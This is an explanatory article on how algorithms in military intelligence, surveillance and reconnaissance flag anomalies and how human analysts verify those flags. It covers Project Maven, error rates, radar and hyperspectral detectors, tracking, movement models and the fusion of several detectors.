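# How Human Analysts Verify AI Anomaly Flags in Military Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance

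## Anomaly flags in military surveillance and the people who review them

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the military work of collecting information about an adversary or an area and interpreting it for the people who must act on it. Surveillance means watching a place or group over time, reconnaissance means going to find out something in particular, and intelligence is what analysts produce from the results. Much of the labour comes after the sensors have collected the data. *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), a study for the US Air Force by the US research institute RAND, describes this work as processing, which converts the raw data into a usable form; exploitation, which is the analysis; and dissemination, which gets the product to whoever needs it.

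Armed forces now use software to screen surveillance data before people review it. A detector is an algorithm that scores incoming data and flags an item for human attention when its score passes a set threshold. Some detectors look for known objects, such as trucks, while others look for anomalies, which are observations that depart from a model of what is normal. In verification, a person checks the flag against evidence and confirms it, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. Militaries keep most of their error rates secret, so public knowledge of how well verification works comes largely from leaked documents, civilian sensor projects, laboratory experiments and investigations of strikes.

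### More data than people can watch

A drone's video camera gives a narrow, detailed view of the ground, in colour by day and in infrared at night. Imaging satellites cover far more, but pass over a given spot only at intervals. Radar works through cloud and darkness, and some radars produce images while others detect moving objects. Ships and aircraft carry radio transponders that broadcast their identity, position and course, but crews can switch them off or enter false details. Phone metadata show which device contacted which, when, and roughly from where, but not the content of the call.

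Video was the first surveillance data to exceed what analysts could review. RAND reported that the Air Force needed up to 192 people to keep one drone patrol over an area around the clock, including up to 30 who only analysed the video. These figures allow for shifts, leave and illness. Daily patrols rose from five in 2004 to 65 in 2014, according to The Guardian's *'When you mess up, people die'* (2015), an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, and by then drones and other aircraft were filming nearly half a million hours a year.

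New cameras increased the demand for analysts. The Air Force's Gorgon Stare sensor covers several square kilometres at once and can supply ten or more separate video views, and RAND expected its successor to supply 65. RAND projected that the total number of views, then under 60, could approach 4,000 by 2015, which would require about 120,000 analysts at 30 per view. An Air Force official gave a similar figure in 2013, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine that the service had roughly 6,000 analysts in its ground stations and would need over 100,000 by about 2015, more than it could possibly hire.

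The best-known estimate for satellites comes from Maxar, a commercial imaging company, whose chief technology officer said in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of imagery from its satellites. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, repeats the estimate without showing how it was calculated. If it is right, about 31,000 analysts would have to work in parallel to finish each day's images before the next day's arrived. Maxar has launched more satellites since, and CSIS adds that the military collects far more than Maxar does. In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, expects that its own data may triple over five to ten years.

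Most surveillance material shows nothing of interest. Video analysts told the Guardian that they spent 80–85% of their time on long-term surveillance in which very little happened. Susan Kalweit, then NGA's director of analysis, said satellite analysts may spend half their time on familiar activity in places where everyone is already looking. Lopez reports in *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown* that Kalweit estimated they have less than a tenth of their time left for unfamiliar activity in unfamiliar places, where surprises come from.

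In Iraq and Afghanistan, CSIS notes, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. The U.S. Air Force has since made selective review official in a manual that directs its ground stations to move away from "exploiting every piece of data collected". Any fair judgement of machine flags therefore has to compare them with human review that leaves some footage unwatched.

### One flag, from the sensor to the report

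In a hypothetical case, a drone circling over a town at night records with its infrared camera eight trucks pulling up at a warehouse that is usually empty.

Data handlers calibrate, filter, label or route sensor data before any analyst works with it. They check the camera's clock and position, convert the recording into a format that other systems can read, and decide which feeds go to which software. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, the Pentagon's main effort to apply AI to such data, told an interviewer that his colleagues once spent 97% of their time getting data together and 3% analysing it. Mistakes at this stage are hard to spot later. If the recorded position is off by 200 metres, for example, everyone's map will show the trucks outside the wrong building.

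The detector then labels the trucks, compares the scene with ordinary night traffic and produces a score. The score passes the threshold, and a flag joins the queue. Triage, the ordering of that queue by how much attention each flag should get, determines whether someone looks within a minute or after the trucks have left. An analyst who opens the flag checks whether these are trucks and whether the gathering is unusual for this street or a wholesaler loads here before every market day.

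An observation that passes review may go straight to people with weapons. In the special operations unit that the Guardian described, three or four people did the work. One watched the video, a geospatial analyst compared it with maps and other data, and a "screener" decided whether to type an observation into the chat channel that the drone's crew read. A mission coordinator sat at the crew's base to make sure they missed nothing important in the chat. One screener, a contractor on 12-hour shifts, said that a typed remark was very hard to take back because the crew would read it "in the most hostile way". In that unit, a person rather than an algorithm raised the first alarm, but a confirmed machine flag is also hard to retract because the crew sees a short message and little of the doubt behind it.

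Larger crews have more layers of oversight. RAND lists an imagery mission supervisor, an editor for imagery reports and a mission commander alongside the analysts. Supervisors assign the work, settle disagreements and are responsible for the reports the crew sends out. In a report, the analysts might state that eight trucks were at a warehouse at a certain time, and how confident they are. The report may be filed, prompt someone to point another sensor at the warehouse, or go to a team that selects targets.

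Finally, the data handlers store the analyst's verdict as a label, an example that developers can later use to train the detector. A hurried verdict can therefore affect the detector after the mission ends. NGA reports that Maven has generated millions of labels, and the agency has planned to spend more than $700 million on labelling by contractors.

### Detection, anomaly, threat and target

People who discuss these systems often use four words interchangeably. A fishing boat that switches off its transponder shows how much the words differ in meaning.

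A detection is a finding that an object of a known type is present, as when a radar satellite picks up a 25-metre hull and software labels it a fishing vessel. An anomaly is a departure from normal, such as the boat's transponder being silent for nine hours when it usually reports every few minutes. Calling the boat a threat is a judgement about what its behaviour means, for instance that the crew is landing weapons. The boat becomes a target when someone with the authority to do so decides that armed force may be used against it.

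An anomaly is not necessarily a military threat. Skippers switch off their transponders to hide a good fishing ground from rivals, to fish without a licence, or to avoid pirates who track the signal, and sometimes the transponder has broken. All of these are anomalies, but none is a military threat. A harder case for anomaly detection is a smuggler who keeps the transponder on and follows the usual route to the usual fishing grounds, because that vessel is a threat but looks normal.

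NGA credits Maven with directing analysts to "abnormal or significant activity". Software can measure how abnormal an activity is by comparing it with past data, but whether it is significant depends on what someone wants to know. Kalweit similarly distinguished between machines that offered alternative explanations, which analysts welcomed, and machines that stated what an activity meant, which they expected to cause friction.

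*Sensing the Threat*, a 2026 paper by Pierson, another former NGA director for analysis, separates two jobs that computer vision (software that interprets images) does well. Change detection finds departures from a known baseline over wide areas, while object monitoring tracks particular vehicles or vessels over time. In one of Pierson's examples, an automated system monitored a container ship after indicators of possibly suspicious activity had marked it as a vessel of interest. The monitoring could gather evidence for or against the suspicion, but the designation was not itself evidence of wrongdoing.

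Pierson also explains why a detection that is good enough for a report may be too coarse for a strike. An analyst counting armour often needs to know only that an object is a tank and not a truck. Someone choosing targets may need to know whether the tank is a T-72 or a T-90, both Russian-designed, because the difference can have legal and escalation consequences. Images labelled in that much detail are scarce, and they go out of date as the adversary modifies or disguises equipment.

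### Hits, misses and false alarms

Whether a flag is correct depends on what event the military is looking for. In a hypothetical example, a navy wants to find boats that secretly pass cargo to another vessel at sea. Its detector flags any boat whose transponder stops transmitting for more than six hours, and in one week it processes the tracks of 1,000 boats.

| | Boat passed cargo | Boat did not | Total |
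|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 30 (hits) | 48 (false alarms) | 78 |
| No flag | 10 (misses) | 912 (correct dismissals) | 922 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Three rates come out of the table:

- Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 30 ÷ 78, or 38%.
- Recall, the share of real events that the detector flags, is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%.
- The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless boats that it flags, is 48 ÷ 960, or 5%.

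Here 62% of flags are wrong, even though the false-alarm rate, which is the share of normal boats that get flagged, is only 5%. Overall accuracy is even more misleading, because the detector is right about 942 boats in 1,000, while one that never flagged anything would be right about 960.

All 48 false alarms are also real anomalies, because those boats' transponders did go silent. A contractor could truthfully report that the software detects silent transponders almost without error, even though the sailors who board the boats find that most trips are wasted.

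Suppose an analyst reviews only the 78 flags, wrongly rejecting 3 of the 30 hits and wrongly confirming 6 of the 48 false alarms. Of the 33 flags the analyst confirms, 27 are correct, so precision rises from 38% to 82%. Recall falls from 75% to 68%, because only 27 of the 40 real transfers are now confirmed. Reviewing flags can remove errors from the list, but it cannot add events the detector missed. The ten missed boats are among the 922 that nobody reviewed, so the analyst's verdicts include no information about them.

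### Reviewing a flag and approving a strike

In both verification and strike approval, a person acts after the machine, and public debate tends to treat the two as a single "human in the loop". The analyst answers factual questions about what something is, where it is and whether it is unusual. The commander who approves an attack has to decide whether the target is a lawful military objective, what harm civilians would suffer, and whether the result justifies that harm. A commander can make these judgments conscientiously and still hit the wrong building if the location came from a flag that nobody had properly checked.

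US policy deals most directly with the commander's decision. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Witnesses at a congressional human rights hearing in September 2026 were more worried about what happens before that decision. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Mysyshyn argued that the person who gives final approval often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged lawmakers to ask whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards. Neither witness estimated how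 often approval fails, and nobody outside the armed forces is able to count the failures.

The boundary also affects which jobs contractors may do. Charles Blanchard, the Air Force's chief lawyer from 2009 to 2013, told the Guardian that having a few contractors among the image analysts was acceptable because many people usually watch the same target. He was uncomfortable with a contractor advising a commander on the target's location, unless the data were clear enough for the commander to confirm it personally.

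Newer software lets people check a detection and order a strike in the same interface. According to CSIS, users of the Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform for this work, can validate the labels that AI has put on objects. They can also select a detected object, compare the aircraft that could strike it by distance, time and fuel, and order the strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, recalled that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. That was slow, but it meant that several people handled each detection before a strike, and any of them might have questioned it.

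### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017, when Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work set up a team to apply machine learning to drone video. Its first task was to find and label vehicles and other objects so that analysts could stop scanning every frame. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against military work, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over as the main contractor. "Maven" still refers to the whole programme, including its image-recognition models. The Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir, shows those models' detections on one map with much other intelligence. At US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

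The Maven Smart System has spread quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year deal to extend the platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces by region or function. By May 2025 it had more than 20,000 users. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that a senior Pentagon official put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September, after a war with Iran in which the platform helped to strike thousands of targets. From 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised staff at every level of its listed commands. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) gives the ceiling of Palantir's contract as nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. The Coast Guard now wants the system,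 according to *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

But the platform also serves logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), so only some of those 100,000 account holders ever review a flag. Pierson, who wants much faster adoption, complains that US imagery analysts still mostly scan pictures and assess change by hand.

Public evidence of performance is mostly about speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, roughly 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the platform to match the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS concludes that the system quickens decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but cites no count of false alarms or misses to support the claim about rigor. NGA describes models that meet or exceed human performance at detection, but gives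 no figures either.

Responsibility for the programme has moved repeatedly. It started under the Pentagon's intelligence undersecretary. In 2022 the department divided it between NGA, which took the imagery work, formally from January 2023, and the Chief Digital and AI Office, which paid for the platform's licences and ran its text-based functions. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to take over all oversight of the platform within 30 days. He also told the department to make the platform a program of record, meaning a permanent line in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September.

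The office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Existing regulations are unchanged. The office's new website names only two officials, fewer than earlier versions did. In *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) reported on 24 November that an anonymous source said the Army colonel who had directed the Maven Smart System no longer held the post, and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who did.

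## How algorithms pick out candidate anomalies

The main types of detector score different things. Object detectors score how closely part of an image resembles labelled examples, and radar detectors score how far an echo rises above the surrounding noise. Spectral detectors score how much a pixel's colour differs from its background, and normalcy models score how improbable a movement is. Each kind of score has its typical errors, so an analyst who knows which type of detector raised a flag knows which errors to look for first.

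### Object detectors

To build an object detector, people draw boxes around the objects in a large set of images and name each one. Training then adjusts a neural network until its boxes and names match the ones people made. For a new image, the network produces many candidate boxes, each with a position, a class such as "truck" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software deletes the boxes that score below a threshold.

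Detectors often draw several boxes around the same truck, so many also remove duplicates. The software divides the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover. If the result exceeds a set limit, often about 0.5, the software keeps only the higher-scoring box. When trucks stand close together and the camera views them at an angle, their boxes can overlap so much that the software deletes a real truck as a duplicate.

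If a detector is calibrated, boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of how detectors perform on unfamiliar data, reports that calibration often breaks down when new images differ from the training images. Wrong boxes may then get high scores and correct boxes low ones. An absence of boxes is even harder to interpret because, as *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out, object detectors give no probability that an area is empty. An analyst who sees no boxes on a street cannot tell whether the chance of a truck being there is 1% or 30%.

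Misses become more common in new places and bad weather. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, describe how vehicle detectors trained in one region do worse in another, where the roads, vehicles, light and camera angle differ. When they added synthetic aerial images to the training data, a standard accuracy score rose by 4–23%. Research on self-driving cars shows that the threshold also contributes. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses a detector whose developers set its thresholds on one collection of road images. On a different collection, its errors were mostly misses.

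Camouflage can leave a vehicle visible but hard to identify. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) used 15 classes of military vehicle, with 24 training images of each. In the test photographs, mostly close-ups from the ground, branches and nets rarely hid the whole vehicle, but they covered the details that distinguish similar models. In images from a satellite or a high drone, the same nets would probably cause a detector to miss more vehicles entirely.

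Most object detectors can only find classes on a fixed list. Newer models accept a typed description, such as "damaged roof with blue tarp", an example from *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026). Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five of these models on 3,592 aerial images containing 80 object classes. The best model reached only 27.6% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Its reported false positive rate was 69%, which presumably means 69% of its boxes were wrong. The models mainly confused one class with another. Performance improved 15-fold when Tsourveloudis cut the list of possible classes from 80 to an average of 3.2.

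### Radar thresholds that follow the noise

A radar image is a grid of cells, each holding the strength of the signal from one patch of land or sea. Waves, rain and the receiver's own electronics add energy to every cell, and the amount varies from place to place. If an algorithm flagged every cell above a fixed threshold, a patch of rough sea could produce many false ship detections.

Constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detectors avoid this by setting the threshold from nearby noise. Weinberg (2017), in *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors*, a guide from Australia's defence science agency, sets out the procedure. The detector tests one cell at a time. It ignores the cells right beside it, because the echo from a large ship may spill into them, and adds up the signals from N cells further out. It then multiplies the sum by a constant, τ, and flags the tested cell if its signal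 is stronger than the result. When the noise follows an exponential distribution, which suits older, low-resolution radars, the probability that noise alone will trigger a flag is:

P = (1 + τ)^(−N)

The noise level does not appear in the formula, so the probability is the same in calm and rough water.

With 32 background cells and a false-alarm probability of one in 10,000, τ is 0.33, and a signal has to be 10.7 times the background average to raise a flag. *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) used 56 background cells, which would lower the multiple to 10.0 for the same probability. If engineers knew the noise level exactly, a multiple of 9.2 would be enough, so estimating the noise from a few cells makes the radar miss some weak targets.

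Even a tiny false-alarm probability produces many false alarms when an image has enough cells. An image of an area 100 kilometres square, divided into cells about 3 metres wide, has roughly a billion cells. If the false-alarm probability is one in a million per cell, noise alone produces about 1,000 false alarms, even if there are no ships in the image.

Engineers could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but they would miss small boats. It often works better to look for groups of pixels, because a ship covers many of them. The method in *An Efficient Method for Evaluating the Feasibility of Spaceborne SAR* (2025) applies a threshold to each pixel, then counts how many pass in each ship-sized window. Suppose one noise pixel in 1,000 passes by chance, a window holds 100 pixels, and a flag requires at least four passes. If the pixels are independent, about 3.6 empty windows in a million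 will raise a flag. The billion-pixel image has 10 million windows, so it produces about 36 false alarms instead of 1,000, with a pixel threshold only half as high. The test will usually miss a boat that covers only two or three pixels.

CFAR detectors also miss targets that have strong neighbours. Suppose the average noise is 1 and a large ship with a signal of 1,000 lies in one of the 32 background cells. The threshold rises from 10.7 to 344, and the detector misses a smaller ship nearby with a signal of 100. Weinberg simulated a variant that ranks the background cells by strength and sets the threshold from one of them, such as the second strongest, and found that it missed fewer targets.

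Sharp boundaries, such as those between calm and rough water, cause both missed targets and false alarms. If the tested cell is in calm water and some background cells are in rough water, the threshold is too high and the detector misses boats. If the tested cell is in rough water, calm background cells lower the threshold and false alarms rise sharply. In high-resolution radar, the sea also produces more strong spikes than the exponential distribution predicts, so the classic detectors either fail to maintain their false-alarm rate or miss too many real targets.

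A CFAR flag means only that something reflected the radar signal strongly. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the standard remedy to a system that Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, proposed in 1993. A fast pre-screening step finds candidate regions, a slower step removes natural clutter, and a classifier identifies what is left, for instance distinguishing a Boeing 737 from an Airbus A330.

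### Unusual pixels and unusual changes

An ordinary colour photograph records three values for each pixel. A hyperspectral sensor often records more than a hundred, one for each narrow band of wavelengths, so it can distinguish materials that look alike to the eye, such as green paint and leaves. The Reed-Xiaoli (RX) detector searches these images for pixels that differ from the background. It doesn't need a description of the target.

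The detector first calculates the average background spectrum, μ. It then calculates a covariance matrix, R, which records how much each band varies and which bands rise and fall together. Each pixel, x, gets the score:

A(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ R⁻¹ (x − μ)

This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a pixel is from the average after allowing for the background's usual variation. Suppose an image has two bands with a correlation of 0.9, each with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. A pixel with values of 120 and 120 scores 4.2, because the bands normally rise together. A pixel with values of 110 and 90 is closer to the average in each band but scores 20, because one band is above average and the other is below.

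*Anomaly testing* (Theiler, 2018) derives this score from the assumption that an anomaly is equally likely to have any spectrum. The best score for a pixel is then a constant divided by p(x), the probability of finding the pixel's spectrum in the background. When the background follows a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, this ratio ranks pixels in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance.

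Real scenes often contain more extreme pixels than a Gaussian distribution predicts, and these cause false alarms. The average and covariance don't capture them well because they mostly reflect the many ordinary pixels. Some versions of RX calculate these statistics from the whole image, while others use a ring of pixels around the one they are testing. A large ring gives steadier statistics but may mix forest with field. A small ring matches the local terrain better, but one or two odd pixels can distort its statistics, so RX may miss vehicles parked close together. RX also flags harmless but rare objects, such as the only swimming pool in a dry town, and misses a truck whose paint matches the surrounding roofs.

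Anomalous change detection compares two images of the same place. Subtracting one directly from the other would flag every difference in sunlight, season and haze, so one method, the chronochrome, first finds the linear transformation, L, that best predicts the second image from the first. For each pixel, with value x in the first image and y in the second, it subtracts the prediction from the actual value, e = y − Lx, and gives the remainder an RX score. This removes most differences that affect the whole scene.

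Another method flags pairs of values that are each common but rarely occur together, using the score ln p(x) + ln p(y) − ln p(x, y). For example, soil and gravel may both be common in a valley, but a pixel that changes from soil to gravel is rare and may show a new road. Theiler reports that this method generally did better than subtraction in experiments.

Both methods depend on lining up the two images, which never works perfectly. If one image is half a pixel out of place, roof edges in that image partly overlap the street in the other, and the detector may flag the outlines of unchanged buildings.

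### How tracks form and break

A single detection shows where a vehicle was at one moment. A tracker has to join detections from successive frames to reconstruct the vehicle's path. It usually does this by predicting where each object should be and matching the predictions to the new detections.

Many trackers make the prediction with a Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate of an object's position and speed and of how uncertain each is. Suppose a truck is 500 metres along a road and moving at 10 metres per second. One second later, the filter predicts that it will be at 510 metres, but the detector finds it at 516. The filter combines the two figures:

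new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is the variance of the prediction divided by the sum of the variances of the prediction and the measurement. If these variances are 8 and 4, K is two-thirds and the new estimate is 514 metres. The filter corrects the speed in a similar way. A noisier camera would give a smaller K and keep the estimate closer to the prediction.

When several vehicles are in view, the tracker must also match detections to tracks. It scores each possible pair, for example by the distance between prediction and detection, and chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total score. Suppose track A's prediction is 2 metres from detection 1 and 3 metres from detection 2, while track B's is 3 and 8 metres from them. Matching A to detection 1, the nearer one, would leave B with detection 2, for a total of 10 metres. The tracker instead matches A to detection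 2 and B to detection 1, for a total of 6. A detection too far from every prediction may start a new track, and the tracker drops a track that goes several frames without a match.

Detection errors therefore lead to tracking errors. In sonar, false detections that persist in the background can start false tracks, and missed detections lower the estimated probability that a real target exists, according to *A Computationally Efficient Likelihood Approximation for Target Tracking in Time-Varying Multipath Channels* (2026).

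Even with a good detector, many tracks break. Suppose the detector finds a vehicle in 90% of frames and the tracker drops a track after three misses in a row. If misses are independent, the tracker will lose a given vehicle about once every 1,110 frames, or every nine minutes at two frames per second. For 500 vehicles, that is more than 3,000 breaks an hour. Real misses tend to cluster where trees, bridges or shadows hide the road, so breaks would be more frequent there.

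Tracking errors can look like strange behaviour. When a truck passes under a bridge, the tracker may end one track and start another on the far side, so one truck seems to vanish and a different one to appear. If two cars meet at a junction and the tracker swaps their identities, each car may seem to turn back the way it came. A model that scores movement cannot distinguish these errors from real movements, and it may rank them above anything the drivers did.

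### Models of normal movement

A normalcy model uses past data to estimate how probable a movement is. A simple score is −ln p, which rises as the probability, p, falls. Suppose 60% of the ships leaving one patch of sea continue along the shipping lane and 0.1% turn towards an empty bay. Continuing scores 0.5, while turning scores 6.9. Averaging the scores for all the steps in a voyage gives a score for the whole path. But if a storm sends 50 ships into the bay for shelter, all 50 will get high scores.

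Some researchers want to apply such models directly to military sensor data. Shorten's *P2.11 Trusted AI Frameworks for Change and Anomaly Detection in Observed ISR* outlines an Australian project that would use ISR detections to learn what is normal, alert operators to significant changes, and show the reasons for each alert.

*Modeling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty for Human Mobility and Anomaly Detection* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes USTAD, a model that works from location data converted into a list of stops of at least five minutes. USTAD hides one stop and predicts its time, length, position and type of place from the person's other stops. For numerical features such as arrival time, it calculates a score by dividing the squared error by twice the variance expected for that person. Being an hour late scores 8 for someone who usually arrives within about 15 minutes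 of the predicted time, but only 0.125 for someone whose arrivals typically vary by two hours.

USTAD also measures how far each stop is from the most similar stops in its training data, and uses whichever score is higher. The researchers first considered using the model's own uncertainty to find unfamiliar events, but this failed to pick out the events they had planted. In one example, USTAD flagged a visit to a healthcare facility by a simulated person who was usually at home from noon until early morning.

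A model can rank events well and still produce mostly false flags. In a simulation of Los Angeles, with 892 anomalies among 3.11 million stops, a randomly chosen anomaly outscored a randomly chosen normal stop 83% of the time. Yet precision, the share of flagged stops that were anomalies, averaged only 2.3% across different levels of recall.

Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a similar result in *BeSTAD* when they compared people's recent routines with their earlier ones. Their model ranked an anomalous person above a normal one 77.5% of the time, but its average precision was below 1%. They attribute the low precision partly to people whose routines had changed significantly but whom the simulation did not label as anomalous, so flagging them counted as a false alarm.

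Another approach scores a whole day instead of a single stop. *IBAD* (Azarijoo, Krumm and Shahabi, 2026) describes each day as a mixture of common patterns, such as working, leisure and staying at home. The score measures how far that mixture is from the one predicted by the person's history. If the prediction is 70% work, 25% leisure and 5% home, a day with 60% work, 35% leisure and 5% home scores 0.03. A day with 5% work, 25% leisure and 70% home scores 1.7. This method can flag a day when someone visited only familiar places but spent their time unusually.

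### Looking for known things or for anything unusual

An object detector needs examples of its targets, while an RX detector or a normalcy model needs only data about what is usual. Given good examples, an object detector can ignore many harmless oddities, but it has no class for a weapon its developers have never seen. The other two methods can flag a new weapon if it changes something the sensor measures, but they will also flag many things of no military interest.

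Labelled examples of anomalies can make a normalcy model much more precise. In *Hyperspectral Trajectory Image for Multi-Month Trajectory Anomaly Detection*, Rahman, Gudavalli and colleagues (2026) trained several models on simulated movements with labelled anomalies. The work was partly funded by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, whose HAYSTAC programme tests such models. In one simulated dataset, USTAD reached an average precision of 53% at picking out anomalous people, and the researchers' own model reached 65%. Wen and colleagues had reported about 8% without labels, on a different sample from the same simulation. But the training and test data contained the same kinds of anomaly, so the higher scores do not show how the models would handle an unfamiliar tactic.

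The researchers' model also scored perfectly at identifying anomalous people in a simulation of Tokyo. Anomalies were common in the simulation, where 46% of people had at least one.

Some systems combine the two approaches. Funk, Lynch and colleagues added a novelty score to an ordinary object detector in *Detecting Novel Objects and Anomalies in Marine Imagery using VIAME*. They trained it on 42 classes of object in satellite images and tested whether it could recognise 18 others as new. In one image, the detector labelled a bus as a small car, but the high novelty score indicated a problem with the label. Overall, the system caught 86% of the buses.

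The system caught none of the eight helicopters. The object detector had not drawn boxes around them, probably because they looked too different from anything in its training data, so they never received a novelty score. A system like this can recognise a new kind of vehicle if it looks enough like a familiar one, but may miss something stranger. It can also mistake a change in conditions for a new object. In one problematic image, it gave high novelty scores to most objects, including familiar ones.

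### Two hard cases for the definition

A spy can look normal to an algorithm that flags unusual movement. Suppose a driver who delivers bread to shops beside an air base every morning starts counting the aircraft on the runway for an enemy. The van's movements stay the same, so lowering the threshold enough to flag it would also flag the other delivery vans.

Theiler's derivation helps to explain the failure. Dividing a constant by p(x) works if anomalies are equally likely to appear anywhere in the data, but a spy who wants to avoid attention will choose common behaviour. If h(x) is the probability that a spy behaves in a certain way, the better score is h(x) ÷ p(x). If a spy copies normal behaviour perfectly, the two probabilities are equal and the score is always 1, so no algorithm can separate the spy from everyone else using those data. Developers would need to measure something else,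 such as the driver's phone calls.

Suppose the same town holds its first marathon. Police close the main roads, thousands of people run through the streets, and vans wait in places where they have never stopped before. A normalcy model will give much of this activity very high anomaly scores. The scores are correct, because nothing like it appears in the past data, but the event is harmless.

Theiler defines an anomaly as any departure from a model of normal and leaves experts to decide which anomalies are interesting. By this definition, the marathon is an anomaly and the spying is not. Limiting the definition to suspicious departures would exclude the marathon, but software could then no longer detect anomalies from movement data alone, because those data contain no measurement of suspicion.

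Even the broad definition depends on which model of normal the software uses. Xie and colleagues give the example of a healthcare worker who commutes at midnight for the night shift. The journey is unusual compared with the rest of the city's travel but routine for that worker. An analyst who receives an alert about that journey needs to know which comparison produced the flag.

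## Combining the output of several detectors

Different types of detectors make different mistakes, so combining them can cancel some of the errors. Several algorithms may search the same images, or a radar and a camera may watch the same stretch of coast. Software then has to turn their outputs into one decision about whether to raise a flag, a step that engineers call fusion. *Automated anomaly detection processor* (Kraiman, Arouh and Webb, 2002) describes a system that used several kinds of tracking data to pick out simulated minelaying among civilian ships in a naval experiment.

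### Counting votes

Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of real events and falsely flag 1% of harmless items. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely.

If the software raises a flag when either detector fires, it misses an event only when both detectors miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Recall rises to 99%, but the false-alarm rate nearly doubles, to 1.99%. If both detectors must fire to raise a flag, recall falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and the false-alarm rate to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%. Among 100,000 harmless items, the first rule produces 1,990 false alarms and the second produces 10.

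With more detectors there are rules in between. A k-of-n rule raises a flag when at least k of n detectors fire. If the detectors are independent and each fires with probability p, the probability of a flag is:

P = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j detectors from n. Setting p to 0.9 gives the recall, and setting it to 0.01 gives the false-alarm rate.

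| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 90% | 1% |
| At least 1 of 3 | 99.9% | 2.97% |
| At least 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| All 3 | 72.9% | 0.0001% |

The two-of-three rule beats a single detector on both measures, as long as all three detectors are working. If one goes offline and the software still requires two votes, both remaining detectors have to flag an anomaly, and recall drops to 81%. The survey *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik et al., 2026) therefore recommends changing the required number of votes when reports are missing.

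### Weighting detectors by reliability

Giving detectors equal votes makes little sense when one is much better than the others. The Chair–Varshney rule weights each detector's output according to its recall, d, and its false-alarm rate, f. A detector that fires adds ln(d ÷ f) to a running total, and one that does not fire adds ln((1 − d) ÷ (1 − f)), which is negative for any useful detector. The software raises a flag if the total passes a threshold.

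Suppose a system combines a radar detector that has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate with two camera detectors that each have 60% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. If only the radar fires, the log-likelihood ratios sum to 4.50 − 0.81 − 0.81 = 2.88, which means this pattern is about 18 times as likely for a real event as for a harmless item. If only the cameras fire, the sum is −2.29 + 1.79 + 1.79 = 1.29, which means the pattern is less than 4 times as likely for a real event. A majority vote would flag the second case and dismiss the first, although the first is stronger evidence of a real event.

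Abdelkader and colleagues note that the rule is optimal only if the detectors' errors are independent and their rates are known. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) explains that engineers also need to know how common events are and how harmful each kind of error is to choose the best threshold. Without that information, they can set a maximum false-alarm rate and choose the threshold with the highest recall within that limit.

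A detector's failure to report an event should count against the event only if the detector could have picked it up. If cloud hides the coast, each camera should contribute zero, and the total for the radar-only case should be 4.50. Software that records "nothing found" when cloud blocked the camera's view will lower the total to 2.88 and may dismiss a real boat.

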